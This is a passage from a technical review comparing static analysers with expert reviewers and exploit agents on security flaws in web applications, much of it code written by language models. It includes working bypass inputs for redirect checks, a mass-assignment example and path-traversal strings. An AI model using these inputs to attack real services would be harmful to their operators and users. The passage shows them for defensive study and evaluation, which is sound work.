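That query now covers both generations of the framework. The standard defence against request forgery is an anti-forgery token, a secret value that a website puts into its own forms and that a malicious site cannot supply. The defence works only if the server checks the token when the form comes back. GitHub's *Missing cross-site request forgery token validation* describes a rule that looks for methods that handle POST requests but lack the `[ValidateAntiForgeryToken]` attribute. GitHub rates the rule's precision as "high" and runs it by default. If the shop uses such tokens elsewhere, the rule should report the `Create` method from the start of this section, though for a different flaw than accepting an order for minus three.

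The high rating is plausible because Microsoft wrote the check behind `[ValidateAntiForgeryToken]` and the programmer has nothing to configure, so the attribute's presence is good evidence that the check works. By contrast, `[Range]` protects the program only if its limits are right and something checks the result, and whether `[Authorize]` is sufficient depends on which users should be admitted. The query can still raise false alarms when programmers put the protection somewhere else. A fix in GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.2 (2026-02-20)* (2026) stopped it from reporting methods that inherit the attribute from a parent class.

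Microsoft's .NET analysers also have three rules in this area. Microsoft's *Use antiforgery tokens in ASP.NET Core MVC controllers* describes CA5391, which reports methods that modify data without an anti-forgery attribute. Microsoft's *Mark verb handlers with ValidateAntiForgeryToken* describes CA3147, a rule for the older framework. Microsoft's *Miss HttpVerb attribute for action methods* describes CA5395, which reports methods that do not state which kind of request they accept. All three are off by default in .NET 9, so a team that keeps the default settings gets none of these alerts. Microsoft says it is safe to suppress CA3147 if the application validates the token in some other way.

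Besides CodeQL's two access-control queries, Semgrep's registry has a C# rule, *csharp.dotnet.security.audit.missing-or-broken-authorization.missing-or-broken-authorization*. Another rule, from the software company Qt, checks more than whether authorisation is present. According to Qt's *C#-CWE-862*, it checks that an ASP.NET Core application identifies the user before deciding what they may do, and enables authorisation before defining its routes. Getting this order wrong is the same sort of mistake as the misplaced `login_required`, and an analyser can find it because the correct order is the same in every application.

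Qt's rules also require each public controller method to carry either `[Authorize]` or `[AllowAnonymous]`, so a programmer has to declare that an open method is intentional. Qt's *C CWE 306* uses the type of request and method names that start with words such as `Delete`, `Transfer` or `Withdraw` to identify methods critical enough to need a login. It might miss a method called `CloseAccount` if nothing else marked it as critical.

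### Checking first and decoding afterwards

Taint rules treat the output of their sanitisers as safe, so a weak sanitiser can also hide a real attack. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a function called `sanitize_html`. An analyser can detect that a program calls the function but usually can't determine whether it makes the text safe for the place where the text ends up.

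For instance, Python's `html.escape` replaces characters such as `<` and quotation marks, which stops a visitor from inserting HTML into a page. But `javascript:alert(1)` contains none of those characters, so it comes out unchanged. It is harmless as ordinary text, but as the target of a link it runs as code in the browser of anyone who clicks it. A rule author who anticipates this case can list separate sanitisers for text and for links.

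The order of checking and decoding matters here as well. OpenAI's main example is a web application that receives an address in a JSON message, checks it against a pattern of permitted addresses, decodes it and redirects the visitor there. In Flask, this could look like:

```python
target = request.json["redirect_url"]
if not re.match(r"/[^/\\]", target):
    abort(400)
return redirect(unquote(target))
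```

The pattern is meant to allow only pages on the same site. It requires a slash followed by any character except a slash or backslash, so `/basket` passes and `//evil.example` fails. The second address should fail because browsers treat an address that starts with two slashes as a link to another website.

An attacker sends `/%2Fevil.example`. The character after the slash is a percent sign, so the address passes the check. Then `unquote` decodes `%2F` to a slash, and the result is `//evil.example`. The server has approved a redirect to the attacker's site, which might imitate the shop's login page. This is an open redirect (CWE-601).

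The programmer can fix it by decoding the address first and checking the result. Both versions have the same source, check, decoding step and sink. If a taint rule counts the pattern check as a sanitiser, it reports neither version, and if it doesn't, it reports both. A better rule could treat the output of `unquote` as untrusted again, and so report only the unfixed version. But it would raise a false alarm if the pattern allowed only letters and slashes, since decoding cannot change such an address. To get all three cases right, the tool has to work out which strings the pattern accepts and what decoding does to them.

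Rule authors often have to assume that a check works. In its February 2026 release, GitHub began counting more ways of testing a string against a regular expression as sanitisers in Java, including for path injection, in which an attacker makes a program open a file of their choice. This reduces false alarms on careful code. But the pattern `[a-z./]+`, which looks strict, accepts `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the intended folder to a system file. An analyser that accepted any pattern as a sanitiser would stop tracing the input at this check.

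### When the framework changes the address

OpenAI's example is invented, but the post also cites a real vulnerability in Express, the JavaScript framework (CVE-2024-29041). Express also changes the address after the check, but by encoding it rather than decoding it. An affected application might contain this code:

```javascript
const target = req.query.next;
if (url.parse(target).host !== "google.com") {
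  return res.status(400).end();
}
res.redirect(target);
```

A test in Express' *Release 4.19.0* (2024) uses an address that defeats such a check.

| Stage | Address | Website it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| When the application checks it | `http://google.com\@apple.com` | google.com |
| After Express encodes it | `http://google.com%5C@apple.com` | apple.com |

`url.parse` treats the backslash as a slash, so it takes google.com as the hostname and the rest as the path. `redirect` then encodes the backslash as `%5C`, which no longer works as a slash. The browser reads `google.com%5C` as a username, because it comes between `//` and `@`, and goes to apple.com.

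NVD's *CVE-2024-29041 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the result as a bypass of "a properly implemented allow list" and rates its severity 6.1 out of 10. The application's programmer had made no mistake. To report the flaw, an analyser would have needed to model the encoding step in `redirect` and how `url.parse` and browsers each read a backslash. According to GitHub, CodeQL's query for open redirects in C# has accepted a check of the address's host as a sanitiser since version 0.8.9. Without this rule, the query would report many safe redirects, but a check of exactly this kind failed in Express.

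People found the problem by looking at how the parts fit together. FDrag0n (2024) reported it in January to the developers of Koa, a similar framework, in *if "\@" in url ,the redirect result doesn't match the host*. Express published a first fix on 20 March, which compared the website's name before and after encoding. Five days later, it replaced that fix with a version that, according to Express (2024), encodes only what comes after the name. In a later Express discussion, *deps*, a maintainer said that addresses with `\` and `%5C` are semantically two different URLs.

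Once somebody has published such a flaw, other tools can find it by comparing the version numbers of a project's packages with a list of known vulnerabilities. Links in FDrag0n's thread show that by 26 March the update service Renovate was already proposing the repaired version to projects that used Express. Comparing versions doesn't help with checks that a company or a language model has written for one application, because nobody publishes warnings about those. Even framework developers find redirect checks hard to get right. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62595* (2025) describes a new bypass in Koa, in code that an earlier advisory had already covered. Koa treated some crafted addresses as safe pages on the same site.

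### OpenAI's case against starting from a static report

OpenAI uses these examples to argue that the hardest vulnerabilities usually aren't data-flow problems. In the redirect examples, an analyser can trace the address from source to sink, but it can't easily determine whether the check still restricts the address after later steps have changed it. OpenAI also cites flaws in which no dangerous data reaches a sink, such as a missing authorisation check or a workflow that lets a customer skip a step.

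The examples support the argument, but the post gives no figures for how many serious vulnerabilities are of this kind. It also describes static analysis mainly as taint analysis, but the rules for missing anti-forgery tokens and for the order of authorisation steps don't trace data from source to sink, and they catch some of the mistakes OpenAI has in mind.

The post gives three reasons why OpenAI chose not to give Codex Security, an AI agent that searches code for vulnerabilities, a static analyser's report to start from. Its alerts might draw the agent back to places the analyser had already searched. The alerts also contain assumptions about which checks work, and the agent might confirm or dismiss them instead of investigating for itself. Finally, OpenAI wants to measure what the agent can find alone, which is difficult if some of its findings come from another tool.

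The first two reasons are plausible predictions about how an agent behaves. OpenAI could test them by running the agent on the same projects with and without a report, but the post presents no such comparison. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it is promoting a product that competes with static analysers for the same budgets. The post's only example of a real vulnerability does not show what the agent can do, since FDrag0n had reported the problem two years earlier.

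OpenAI nevertheless calls static analysis tools "still very important". It recommends them for enforcing coding standards, catching simple flows from source to sink, and finding known patterns in large amounts of code. Its third reason matters to a company developing an agent, but much less to a team that wants to find as many flaws as possible. Such a team can run the agent and the analyser separately and combine the results, which also avoids the other two problems.

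## How often do the tools agree with expert reviewers?

Human reviewers can consider what a program is for and who should be allowed to use it, so their judgments are a natural ground truth for the missing and ineffective checks that analysers often overlook. But few studies of generated code have collected judgments from both reviewers and analysers on the same programs, including those in which the analyser found nothing.

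### A search for smells in 2024

In *Can We Trust Large Language Models Generated Code?*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2024) gave five programming tasks to ChatGPT, Google Bard, GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer. Three tasks called for small C++ programs, one for a contact manager in C# and one for a news service in Python with Flask. Each assistant did every task three times, producing 60 programs in total. The first prompt included no advice on security (zero-shot), the second included one example of secure coding (one-shot) and the third included several (few-shot).

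The team scanned the programs with Snyk's commercial analyser, Amazon's code scanner and a plugin called Sixth, which is built on a GPT language model. They report 111 weaknesses in the 20 zero-shot programs, although their per-program figures add up to 107. The few-shot programs had fewer weaknesses, and the average reduction ranged from 6% for CodeWhisperer to 38% for Copilot. The researchers then examined the few-shot programs for security smells that the scanners might not report.

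The paper reports 32 smells in Copilot's programs (7 of high severity, 16 medium and 9 low) and 30 in CodeWhisperer's (5 high, 17 medium and 8 low). Bard's programs had the most high-severity smells, with 10, and ChatGPT's had the most medium-severity ones, with 21. The paper gives one example for each assistant and type of task.

| Assistant | C++ programs | C# contact manager | Python news service |
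|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Opens whatever file the user names | Tests `ModelState.IsValid` but lacks data validation | Routes lack input validation |
| Google Bard | Cleans email addresses only crudely | Encodes HTML by hand | Routes do not validate input |
| GitHub Copilot | Fixed path to the database file | Insufficient error handling | Accepts changes through POST and PUT without validation |
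| CodeWhisperer | Binds user input directly to SQL statements | Uses `RequireHttps` without further checks | Limits requests only on the login route |

CodeWhisperer's flaws involving the rate limit and the `RequireHttps` attribute depend on context, so rules usually miss them. But SQL injection and opening any file the user names are standard targets for taint analysis. The SQL example may not be a flaw, because in most database libraries programmers write parameterised queries by binding values to a statement. ChatGPT's contact manager is also hard to judge. Elsewhere, the paper includes a few-shot version with `[Required]` and a 50-character limit on the contact's name, so some validation was present, and the table doesn't specify what was missing.

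Mohsin and colleagues do not match the smells with the scanners' alerts, so nobody can calculate from their results how many smells the scanners missed. The scanners may have reported some of the same problems under a CWE number. The results also don't isolate traditional static analysis, because Snyk's and Amazon's tools found only around 80% of the vulnerabilities and the team used the GPT-based plugin to look for more. The study is still good evidence that generated code can contain these context-dependent flaws even after the model has seen examples of secure coding.

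### How researchers checked the tools in 2025

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, made the missing comparison between the tools and expert reviewers. They first surveyed papers from leading software engineering journals and conferences in 2025 to see how other researchers evaluated generated code. Of the nine code generation studies they list, eight used static analysers such as CodeQL, Bandit or SonarQube, and four of those eight included no manual inspection.

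Studies in which people inspected the code rarely reported how the reviewers' verdicts differed from the tools'. According to Firouzi and Ghafari, Fu and colleagues had two reviewers inspect code that a filter had selected as insecure. Tony and colleagues reviewed the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL and discarded the false ones. Gong and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable if a reviewer or either of two tools flagged it, so every false alarm counted as a vulnerability.

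Researchers still often check only the tools' alerts. For *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), an expert reviewed the alerts on a random sample of generated projects and judged 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's to be genuine. This is respectable precision, but the expert did not look for flaws in code without alerts. The audit therefore can't measure recall, and a tool could do well on it while missing 99% of flaws.

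### Expert labels for 1,080 programs

Firouzi and Ghafari had people label every program, whether or not a tool had flagged it. The programs came from an earlier experiment, *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025), which Ghafari co-wrote. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote them in Python using Recursive Criticism and Improvement, in which the model criticises its own code and then rewrites it. Firouzi and Ghafari kept the 108 tasks that concern one of the 25 most dangerous CWE types, with ten programs for each task.

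Each task targets a single weakness. The reviewers judged only whether the program contained that weakness, so a program for an SQL injection task could count as secure even if it stored passwords in plain text. The reviewers were a doctoral student and a master's student. One labelled all 1,080 programs, and the other independently labelled 108 of them, one for each task. A faculty expert settled any disagreements that remained after discussion.

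The paper gives their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both reviewers call 39% of programs vulnerable, they will agree on about 52% by chance. A kappa of 0.94 then means that they agreed on about 97% of the 108 programs and disagreed on roughly three. Each of the other 972 programs had only one reviewer.

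The reviewers found the target weakness in 39% of the programs. The paper reports recall and precision for each tool and for the programs that both tools flagged.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Flagged by both | 30% | 76% |

CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep missed nearly half. Semgrep found more because it flagged twice as many programs, but almost half of the programs it flagged were secure. Since 39% of all the programs were vulnerable, a tool that flagged programs at random would have a precision of 39%, so Semgrep's alerts were only slightly better than random flagging.

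Both tools have lower precision here than in the alert audit for *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*. One likely reason is that the auditor checked whether each alert was right about the weakness it named, whereas these reviewers checked only for the weakness the task targeted. A correct alert about a different flaw would have counted as a false alarm if the comparison included it.

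The choice of programs may also have lowered recall. Bruni and colleagues used CodeQL and Semgrep to compare the security of prompting techniques, and by that measure one round of self-criticism repaired 64.7% of GPT-4o's flawed programs. Firouzi and Ghafari chose this technique because it had done best. Self-criticism probably removes many textbook flaws that the tools would have caught, so a larger share of the remaining flaws are ones the tools can't detect. Recall might be higher on code that GPT-4o wrote without self-criticism.

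### Two sets of figures that do not match

The published percentages give approximate counts. About 421 of the 1,080 programs (39%) were vulnerable. CodeQL's recall was 34%, so it flagged about 143 of them. Those 143 were 67% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 214 programs in all, of which about 71 were secure. The same steps give the counts for Semgrep.

| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
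| Vulnerable and flagged | 143 | 227 |
| Vulnerable but not flagged | 278 | 194 |
| Secure but flagged | 71 | 210 |
| Secure and not flagged | 588 | 449 |
| Accuracy calculated from these counts | 68% | 63% |
| Agreement reported in the paper | 61% | 65% |

The last two rows should be the same, since both describe how often a tool's verdict matched the reviewers'. Rounding can't explain the difference, because it changes the calculated figures by only about one percentage point. The tool that did better is also different in each row.

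The reconstructed counts do fit another result in the paper. They imply that CodeQL flagged 20% of the programs and Semgrep 40%, and these are the shares that Firouzi and Ghafari report. The mistake is therefore more likely to be in the agreement figures. If those were right after all, the recall and precision would have to change. Let *A* be the share of programs on which tool and reviewers agree, *V* the share that is vulnerable and *F* the share that the tool flags. The share that is both vulnerable and flagged is then

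(A + V + F − 1) / 2

For CodeQL, this gives (0.61 + 0.39 + 0.20 − 1) / 2, or 10% of all programs. Its recall would fall to 26% and its precision to 50%. Semgrep's recall and precision would rise slightly, to 56% and 55%.

On either set of figures, the tools agree with the reviewers little more often than a rule that calls every program secure, which would agree on 61% of programs. CodeQL's agreement is zero to seven percentage points higher than that, and Semgrep's is two to four points higher. Each tool's kappa with the reviewers, calculated from the reconstructed counts, is only about 0.2 to 0.3, while the reviewers' kappa with each other is 0.94.

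Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, and the reviewers passed 61%. These totals make Semgrep look more accurate than it was, because its 194 misses and 210 false alarms nearly cancelled out.

CodeQL flagged only about 17 vulnerable programs that Semgrep had missed, and both tools flagged about 126 others. Together they would have flagged 244 of the 421 vulnerable programs, a recall of 58%, along with about 240 false alarms. The 166 programs that both tools flagged would be a good place for a reviewer to start, since about three-quarters of them were vulnerable, but repairing only those would leave 70% of the vulnerable programs unfixed.

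### A redirect that neither tool flagged

Firouzi and Ghafari give an example of a flaw that both tools missed, in a program that checks a web address against a regular expression before redirecting the visitor there. They consider the check too weak and name two addresses, containing `@` and `%`, that they say would get past it.

In the printed code, however, the regular expression allows neither character, so it appears to reject both addresses. The program may have some other flaw, or the printed version may differ from the one the reviewers examined. But if the code is as printed and the reviewers based their label on those two addresses, the label was wrong and the tools correctly reported nothing.

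One doubtful label out of 1,080 has little effect on the result, and many would have to be wrong to change it. For CodeQL's recall to reach 50%, about 135 of the 421 programs the reviewers labelled vulnerable would have to be secure. If the reviewers were wrong as often as they disagreed with each other, only about 30 of the 1,080 labels would be wrong. Even if all 30 were on secure programs that the tools had correctly passed, CodeQL's recall would rise only to 37% and Semgrep's to 58%.

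Disagreement between the reviewers, however, reveals only the mistakes they did not share. If both wrongly believed that a certain pattern lets an attack through, their labels would still agree. One misjudged pattern could also produce ten wrong labels, because GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each task and these may closely resemble one another.

The results also cover only one model, one language and two tools, on short benchmark tasks. The model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and is long out of date. Semgrep has not done better on newer code, though. When Lunghi and colleagues used successful exploits as the ground truth, it flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

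### Complete services under three kinds of test

In a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) examined complete web services, which have more places where a check can be missing than a short benchmark program does. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote five versions of five services, 75 in all. The services handled user logins, documents with different rights for different roles, file uploads, payments, and webhooks (messages one service sends to another when something happens). The prompts described the required functions and did not mention security.

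Khan first scanned the code with Bandit and Semgrep, which raised alerts in 61 of the 75 services. After checking the alerts by hand, he dismissed 34% as false, including warnings about random numbers that mock payment systems used to simulate successful and failed payments. Of the remaining 107 findings, 40 concerned hard-coded credentials and 33 concerned servers that listen on all network addresses, which Bandit labels CWE-605. Most of the rest concerned poor error handling or settings that let other websites call the service. None concerned missing authorisation or business logic, the rules about what a service should allow its users to do.

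He then ran the services and tested them with Schemathesis, a tool that reads a service's interface description and generates many valid and invalid requests. The tests produced 161 findings, 70 of them crashes. The payment services looked more dangerous than they had in the static analysis, accounting for 41 of the 86 high-severity findings in this test but only 11 of the 107 static findings. The document services looked fairly safe mainly because Schemathesis had no account and could not log in.

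Finally, Khan read the code of 30 services and attacked them by hand. For each task he chose the three services with the fewest confirmed findings from the first two tests and the three with the most. He found 45 flaws in 22 of the 30. An appendix lists each service's static findings and final verdict, so readers can compare the two.

| | Vulnerable | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one static finding | 14 | 2 | 16 |
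| No static finding | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 22 | 8 | 30 |

Of the 14 services with no static finding, eight were vulnerable. The static tools had a recall of 64% and a precision of 88%, both higher than in the GPT-4o study. Their accuracy was 67%, lower than the 73% from calling every service vulnerable.

Even these figures overstate how well the tools agree with expert reviewers. Khan had already removed the false alarms by hand, and he chose services with very many or very few findings, which left out the middling cases, where a scan is least informative. Counting by service also credits the tools with flaws they did not find. One of DeepSeek's document services had eight static findings and counts as caught, but neither the static tools nor Schemathesis reported the flaw that let any visitor become an administrator.

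### Flaws that only the audit found

That flaw came from the way the service described a new user. In FastAPI, the Python framework that all 75 services used, a class lists the fields that a request may contain. This shortened version has the same problem:

```python
class UserBase(BaseModel):
    username: str
    role: str

class UserCreate(UserBase):
    password: str

@app.post("/users")
def create_user(user: UserCreate):
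    save(user)
```

`UserCreate` inherits `role` from `UserBase`, so a visitor who registers can add `"role": "admin"` to the request and the service will save it. Security specialists call this mass assignment. The framework's validation accepts the request because `role` is a valid field. To report the flaw, a rule would need to detect that `role` controls what a user may do and that anyone can call this route.

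Khan found the same flaw in two of GPT-5.2's document services, but he also writes that all three models allowed only administrators to create accounts in this task. If that is true of these two services, the field is harmless, because an administrator is supposed to choose the new user's role. The case for a flaw is stronger for DeepSeek, whose printed route has no visible login requirement.

Another of GPT-5.2's document services had no static findings, but it read the whole request into memory before checking the API key. Khan sent a 500-megabyte request without valid credentials, and the service ran out of memory and crashed. A reviewer who saw the key check in the function's first lines could easily conclude that the route was protected.

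Several flaws concerned business logic. A payment service by GPT-5.2 checked whether a customer had already paid for an order before charging them. But it did not lock the order in the database during the check, so two nearly simultaneous requests could both pass. When Khan sent simultaneous requests, the service charged for the same order more than once. One of GPT-5.2's file services accepted only certain file types, but it relied on the type the sender declared. When Khan declared no type, the service stored a Windows program.

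At least one miss did not depend on context. One of DeepSeek's webhook services sent a request to any address that a user supplied, including addresses inside its own network. This flaw, known as server-side request forgery, could let an attacker reach the database server. The code passed the address directly from the user's request to the function that sent the outgoing request, and taint analysis can follow this kind of path from source to sink. Khan reports that neither Bandit nor Semgrep warned about it. Better rules could catch the flaw without any knowledge of what the service was for.

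Khan's appendix doesn't support his statement that several services passed both the static and dynamic tests but failed the manual one. Only two of the 30 services had no findings in either test, and he judged both secure. All eight vulnerable services that passed the static tests had at least one finding from Schemathesis, though often about a different problem.

### What a reviewer's verdict is worth

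Expert labels are most convincing when the reviewer demonstrates the flaw. The double charge and the memory crash happened in running programs, so readers can accept them without trusting Khan's judgement. Other findings depend on what a reviewer counts as insecure. For example, when Khan checked the alerts, he confirmed static findings in two webhook services as genuine, yet he called both services secure after the audit.

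He also used the services' test results to choose which ones to audit and what problems to look for. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it means his verdicts were not independent of the tools. In a stricter comparison, the reviewers would not see any alerts until they had finished labelling. At least two reviewers would also label every program, which neither Khan nor Firouzi and Ghafari could offer.

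A verdict of "secure" is weaker than one of "vulnerable", because it means only that a reviewer looked for certain flaws and did not find them. Some of the programs that Firouzi and Ghafari count as secure may have serious weaknesses that the tasks did not target. Sometimes no one has reviewed the code. Khan writes that Gemini had no findings on the payment task, but according to his appendix, none of the six payment services he audited was Gemini's.

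Reviewers also make plain mistakes. Khan reports that DeepSeek's payment code calculated imprecisely, adding 19.99 and 0.10 to get 20.09000000001 instead of 20.10. The correct sum is 20.09, so the figure given in the thesis is off by a cent, while the program's result is off by only a hundred-billionth. This mistake is easy to check with a calculator. Someone could settle the disputed redirect almost as easily by running the program and sending it the two addresses.

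## How much code that passes the scan can still be exploited?

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) looked for flaws that show up when a program runs, like Khan's double charge, in code that static analysers had passed. They scanned 1,355 Python files with Bandit and Semgrep and excluded the 701 that triggered an alert of any severity or confidence. They then tried to exploit the remaining 654.

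Pourleyli and colleagues measured the share of unflagged programs that are insecure, rather than recall. That share matters more to a developer who has just received a clean report. In the invented example of 100 programs, 26 of the 80 unflagged programs (33%) were insecure.

### Attacking 654 clean files

The team first had OpenAI's small language model gpt-5.4-nano read each clean file and propose flaws. Before reporting a flaw, the model had to retrieve MITRE's definition of its CWE type. It read each file five times, and the team kept only flaws that appeared in at least three runs. This left 394 candidates in 235 files, counting each pairing of a file and a CWE type as one candidate.

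An exploit agent running on the same model then tried to show that each candidate vulnerability could be exploited. It looked up real vulnerabilities of the same type, wrote a test program and ran it in an isolated container with no network access and 256 MB of memory. To confirm a command injection, the test had to make the program run a command it was not supposed to. A crash counted only if crashing was the weakness being tested. The agent ended each run with one of four verdicts.

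| Verdict | Meaning | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The test demonstrated the flaw | 120 (30.5%) |
| Partial | The program's behaviour fitted the flaw, but the evidence fell short of a full exploit | 20 (5.1%) |
| Not triggered | Several attempts produced no evidence of the flaw | 208 (52.8%) |
| Inconclusive | The agent could not test the candidate reliably in the container | 46 (11.7%) |

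The agent worked on each candidate five times, and a flaw counted as confirmed only if at least three runs confirmed it. The 120 confirmed flaws were in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that passed the scan. Including the partial results raises this to 95 files, or 14.5%.

It isn't clear how much testing the agent did before each verdict. The paper reports 1,304 container executions, or about 3.3 per candidate, but the agent made 1,970 runs. If the executions were counted across all of those runs, the agent reached a verdict in at least a third of them without executing anything. If they were counted for only one run per candidate, the agent typically tried three tests before deciding, which would be much more reassuring.

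The whole process took 28.7 hours and used 96.3 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Bandit and Semgrep scanned all 1,355 files in only 77 seconds of that time. The exploit agent used 71.7 million of the tokens. Overall, the process averaged about 1.2 million tokens and 21 minutes per file with a confirmed flaw.

### Which flaws the agent confirmed

Eight types of weakness account for 90 of the 120 confirmed flaws. The last column of the table shows whether Bandit or Semgrep reported the type anywhere in the collection.

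| Type | Weakness | Confirmed | Reported in other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-400 | Uncontrolled use of resources | 27 | Yes |
| CWE-338 | Weak random number generator | 15 | No |
| CWE-330 | Values that are not random enough | 14 | Yes |
| CWE-916 | Password hash that is too quick to compute | 9 | No |
| CWE-22 | Path traversal | 7 | Yes |
| CWE-73 | User controls a file name or path | 6 | No |
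| CWE-770 | No limit on resources | 6 | No |
| CWE-862 | Missing authorisation | 6 | No |

The 12 confirmed cases of CWE-770 and CWE-862 are the kind of flaw one would expect the tools to miss. The files with confirmed flaws had no alerts at all, so the tools missed these particular flaws under any label. In other files, the absence of CWE-770 alerts may partly be a matter of labels, because Bandit did report CWE-400 there, and CWE-770 is a narrower form of it. CWE-338 is similarly a narrower form of CWE-330.

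A confirmed case of missing authorisation is harder to interpret. A test can show that a function returns a record to a caller who hasn't logged in. The repaired `find_user` would fail such a test in both the staff directory and the clinic, though only the clinic has a vulnerability. The paper does not describe its six cases, but the team has published the test programs, so others can check whether each file made clear who should have access.

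The candidates for CWE-20, improper input validation, produced no confirmed exploits, but the programs may still have validated their input poorly. The shop's order for minus three items runs without an error, and an agent that sees only the code, like a static analyser, isn't told which quantities the shop accepts. The model may also have reported missing validation under a more specific type, such as path traversal, when it had an obvious effect, such as letting a visitor read a system file.

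At the other extreme, the agent confirmed all 29 candidates for the two types of weak randomness. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that confirming such a flaw often means only showing that the program uses a generator unsuitable for cryptography. This is a serious problem when the program generates password-reset codes but not when it shuffles a playlist. Some of these cases may therefore be security smells, like a harmless use of MD5.

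The resource flaws also call for caution, because a container with only 256 MB can run out of memory at a point where an ordinary server would continue. Resource exhaustion and weak randomness account for 56 of the 120 confirmed flaws, and the team notes that these weaknesses are among the easiest to demonstrate and often among the less damaging.

### Code that was meant to be dangerous

The files came from three collections. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether coding agents will run risky code. CyberNative is a set of vulnerable programs written by language models. SecurityEval is a hand-picked set of 121 Python tasks. *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (2024) reports that the set covers 69 CWE types and includes a vulnerable solution to each task.

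| Collection | Files | Candidates | Confirmed | Share of candidates confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | 810 | 315 | 106 | 33.7% |
| CyberNative | 424 | 42 | 12 | 28.6% |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 37 | 2 | 5.4% |

RedCode supplied 88% of the confirmed flaws, so the overall result mostly reflects RedCode. RedCode started with 25 short, risky Python programs and automatically expanded each into 30 variants, so many of the 106 confirmed flaws could be repetitions of a few originals. The programs are also deliberately dangerous, unlike an application that someone asks a model to build and then deploys.

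Pourleyli and colleagues describe only one of the three collections, CyberNative, as model-written. Its 12 confirmed flaws are in at most 12 of its 424 files, or less than 3%. The rate among files that passed the scan must be higher, but the paper doesn't report how many passed, so it gives no figure for generated code alone that is comparable to the 12.7%.

For this collection of files, however, 12.7% is probably too low. The model proposed no flaws in 419 of the 654 clean files, so the exploit agent never attacked those 419. Some of the 254 candidates that ended as "not triggered" or "inconclusive" may also be exploitable outside the container, for instance if the attack needs a network connection.

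Using the same model to propose and verify flaws may have inflated the figure. If the model wrongly classifies a pattern as dangerous, it may propose a flaw and then write a test that appears to confirm it. All five runs can make the same mistake, so the vote does little to catch it, and no person checked the verdicts. Pourleyli and colleagues suggest using models from different developers for the two stages or having people audit a sample.

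The tools' recall also cannot be calculated from these results, because the team tested only unflagged files. Calculating it would require knowing which flagged programs are exploitable too.

### Three benchmarks and three kinds of ground truth

Lunghi and colleagues had three language models write programs for three Python benchmarks, then compared the alerts from Bandit and Semgrep with each benchmark's own measure of security. They counted only programs that worked. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, are older and open. The third, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, is larger and more recent.

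*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has 392 tasks based on 28 scenarios, and in each task a model writes the server side of an application. Lunghi and colleagues used the 84 tasks that call for a single Python file. They started each application in a container, attacked it with the benchmark's exploits, and counted it as insecure if at least one succeeded. A successful exploit is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but an application that withstood these attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

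SecEvalPlus contains 140 short programming tasks, ten for each of 14 types of weakness. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators wrote separate functional and security tests for every task, on average about four functional tests and five security tests. A program counts as insecure if it fails any security test.

RiskyPy has no such tests. To establish the ground truth for a version with 73 tasks, Lunghi and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-5.1, whether each program contained a vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. Experienced engineers often disagree on this question. When two software engineers independently labelled 50 programs to check the model's judgements, they agreed with each other on only 66%, while the model agreed with one of them on 74% and with the other on 72%.

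The table gives the results for working programs. For DeepSeek and Qwen-72B, it combines three runs of every task.

| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, Qwen-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| BaxBench, Qwen-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 166 | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.6% | 83.3% |
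| SecEvalPlus, Qwen-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.3% | 80.0% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 347 | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 81.0% | 61.2% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 211 | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

Recall ranges from about 4% to 94% with the same tools and largely the same rules. Semgrep's recall on the expert-labelled GPT-4o programs was 54%, in the middle of that range.

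Precision varies too, but it mostly follows the share of programs that are insecure. On SecEvalPlus, 80% of Qwen-72B's flagged programs were insecure, compared with 81% of all its working programs, so picking programs at random would have done just as well. On BaxBench, the tools flagged about 57 of DeepSeek's 166 working applications. Of those flagged, 22 (39%) were exploitable, slightly below the rate for all 166.

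### How the choice of tasks changes recall

Much of the range in recall comes from how the benchmarks' tasks were chosen. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi et al., 2026) started with 12 risky areas of programming, such as shell commands, XML parsing and database queries. A DeepSeek model wrote a task for each of the 298 possible combinations of up to three areas. Tasks that a small model could not solve were dropped as too difficult.

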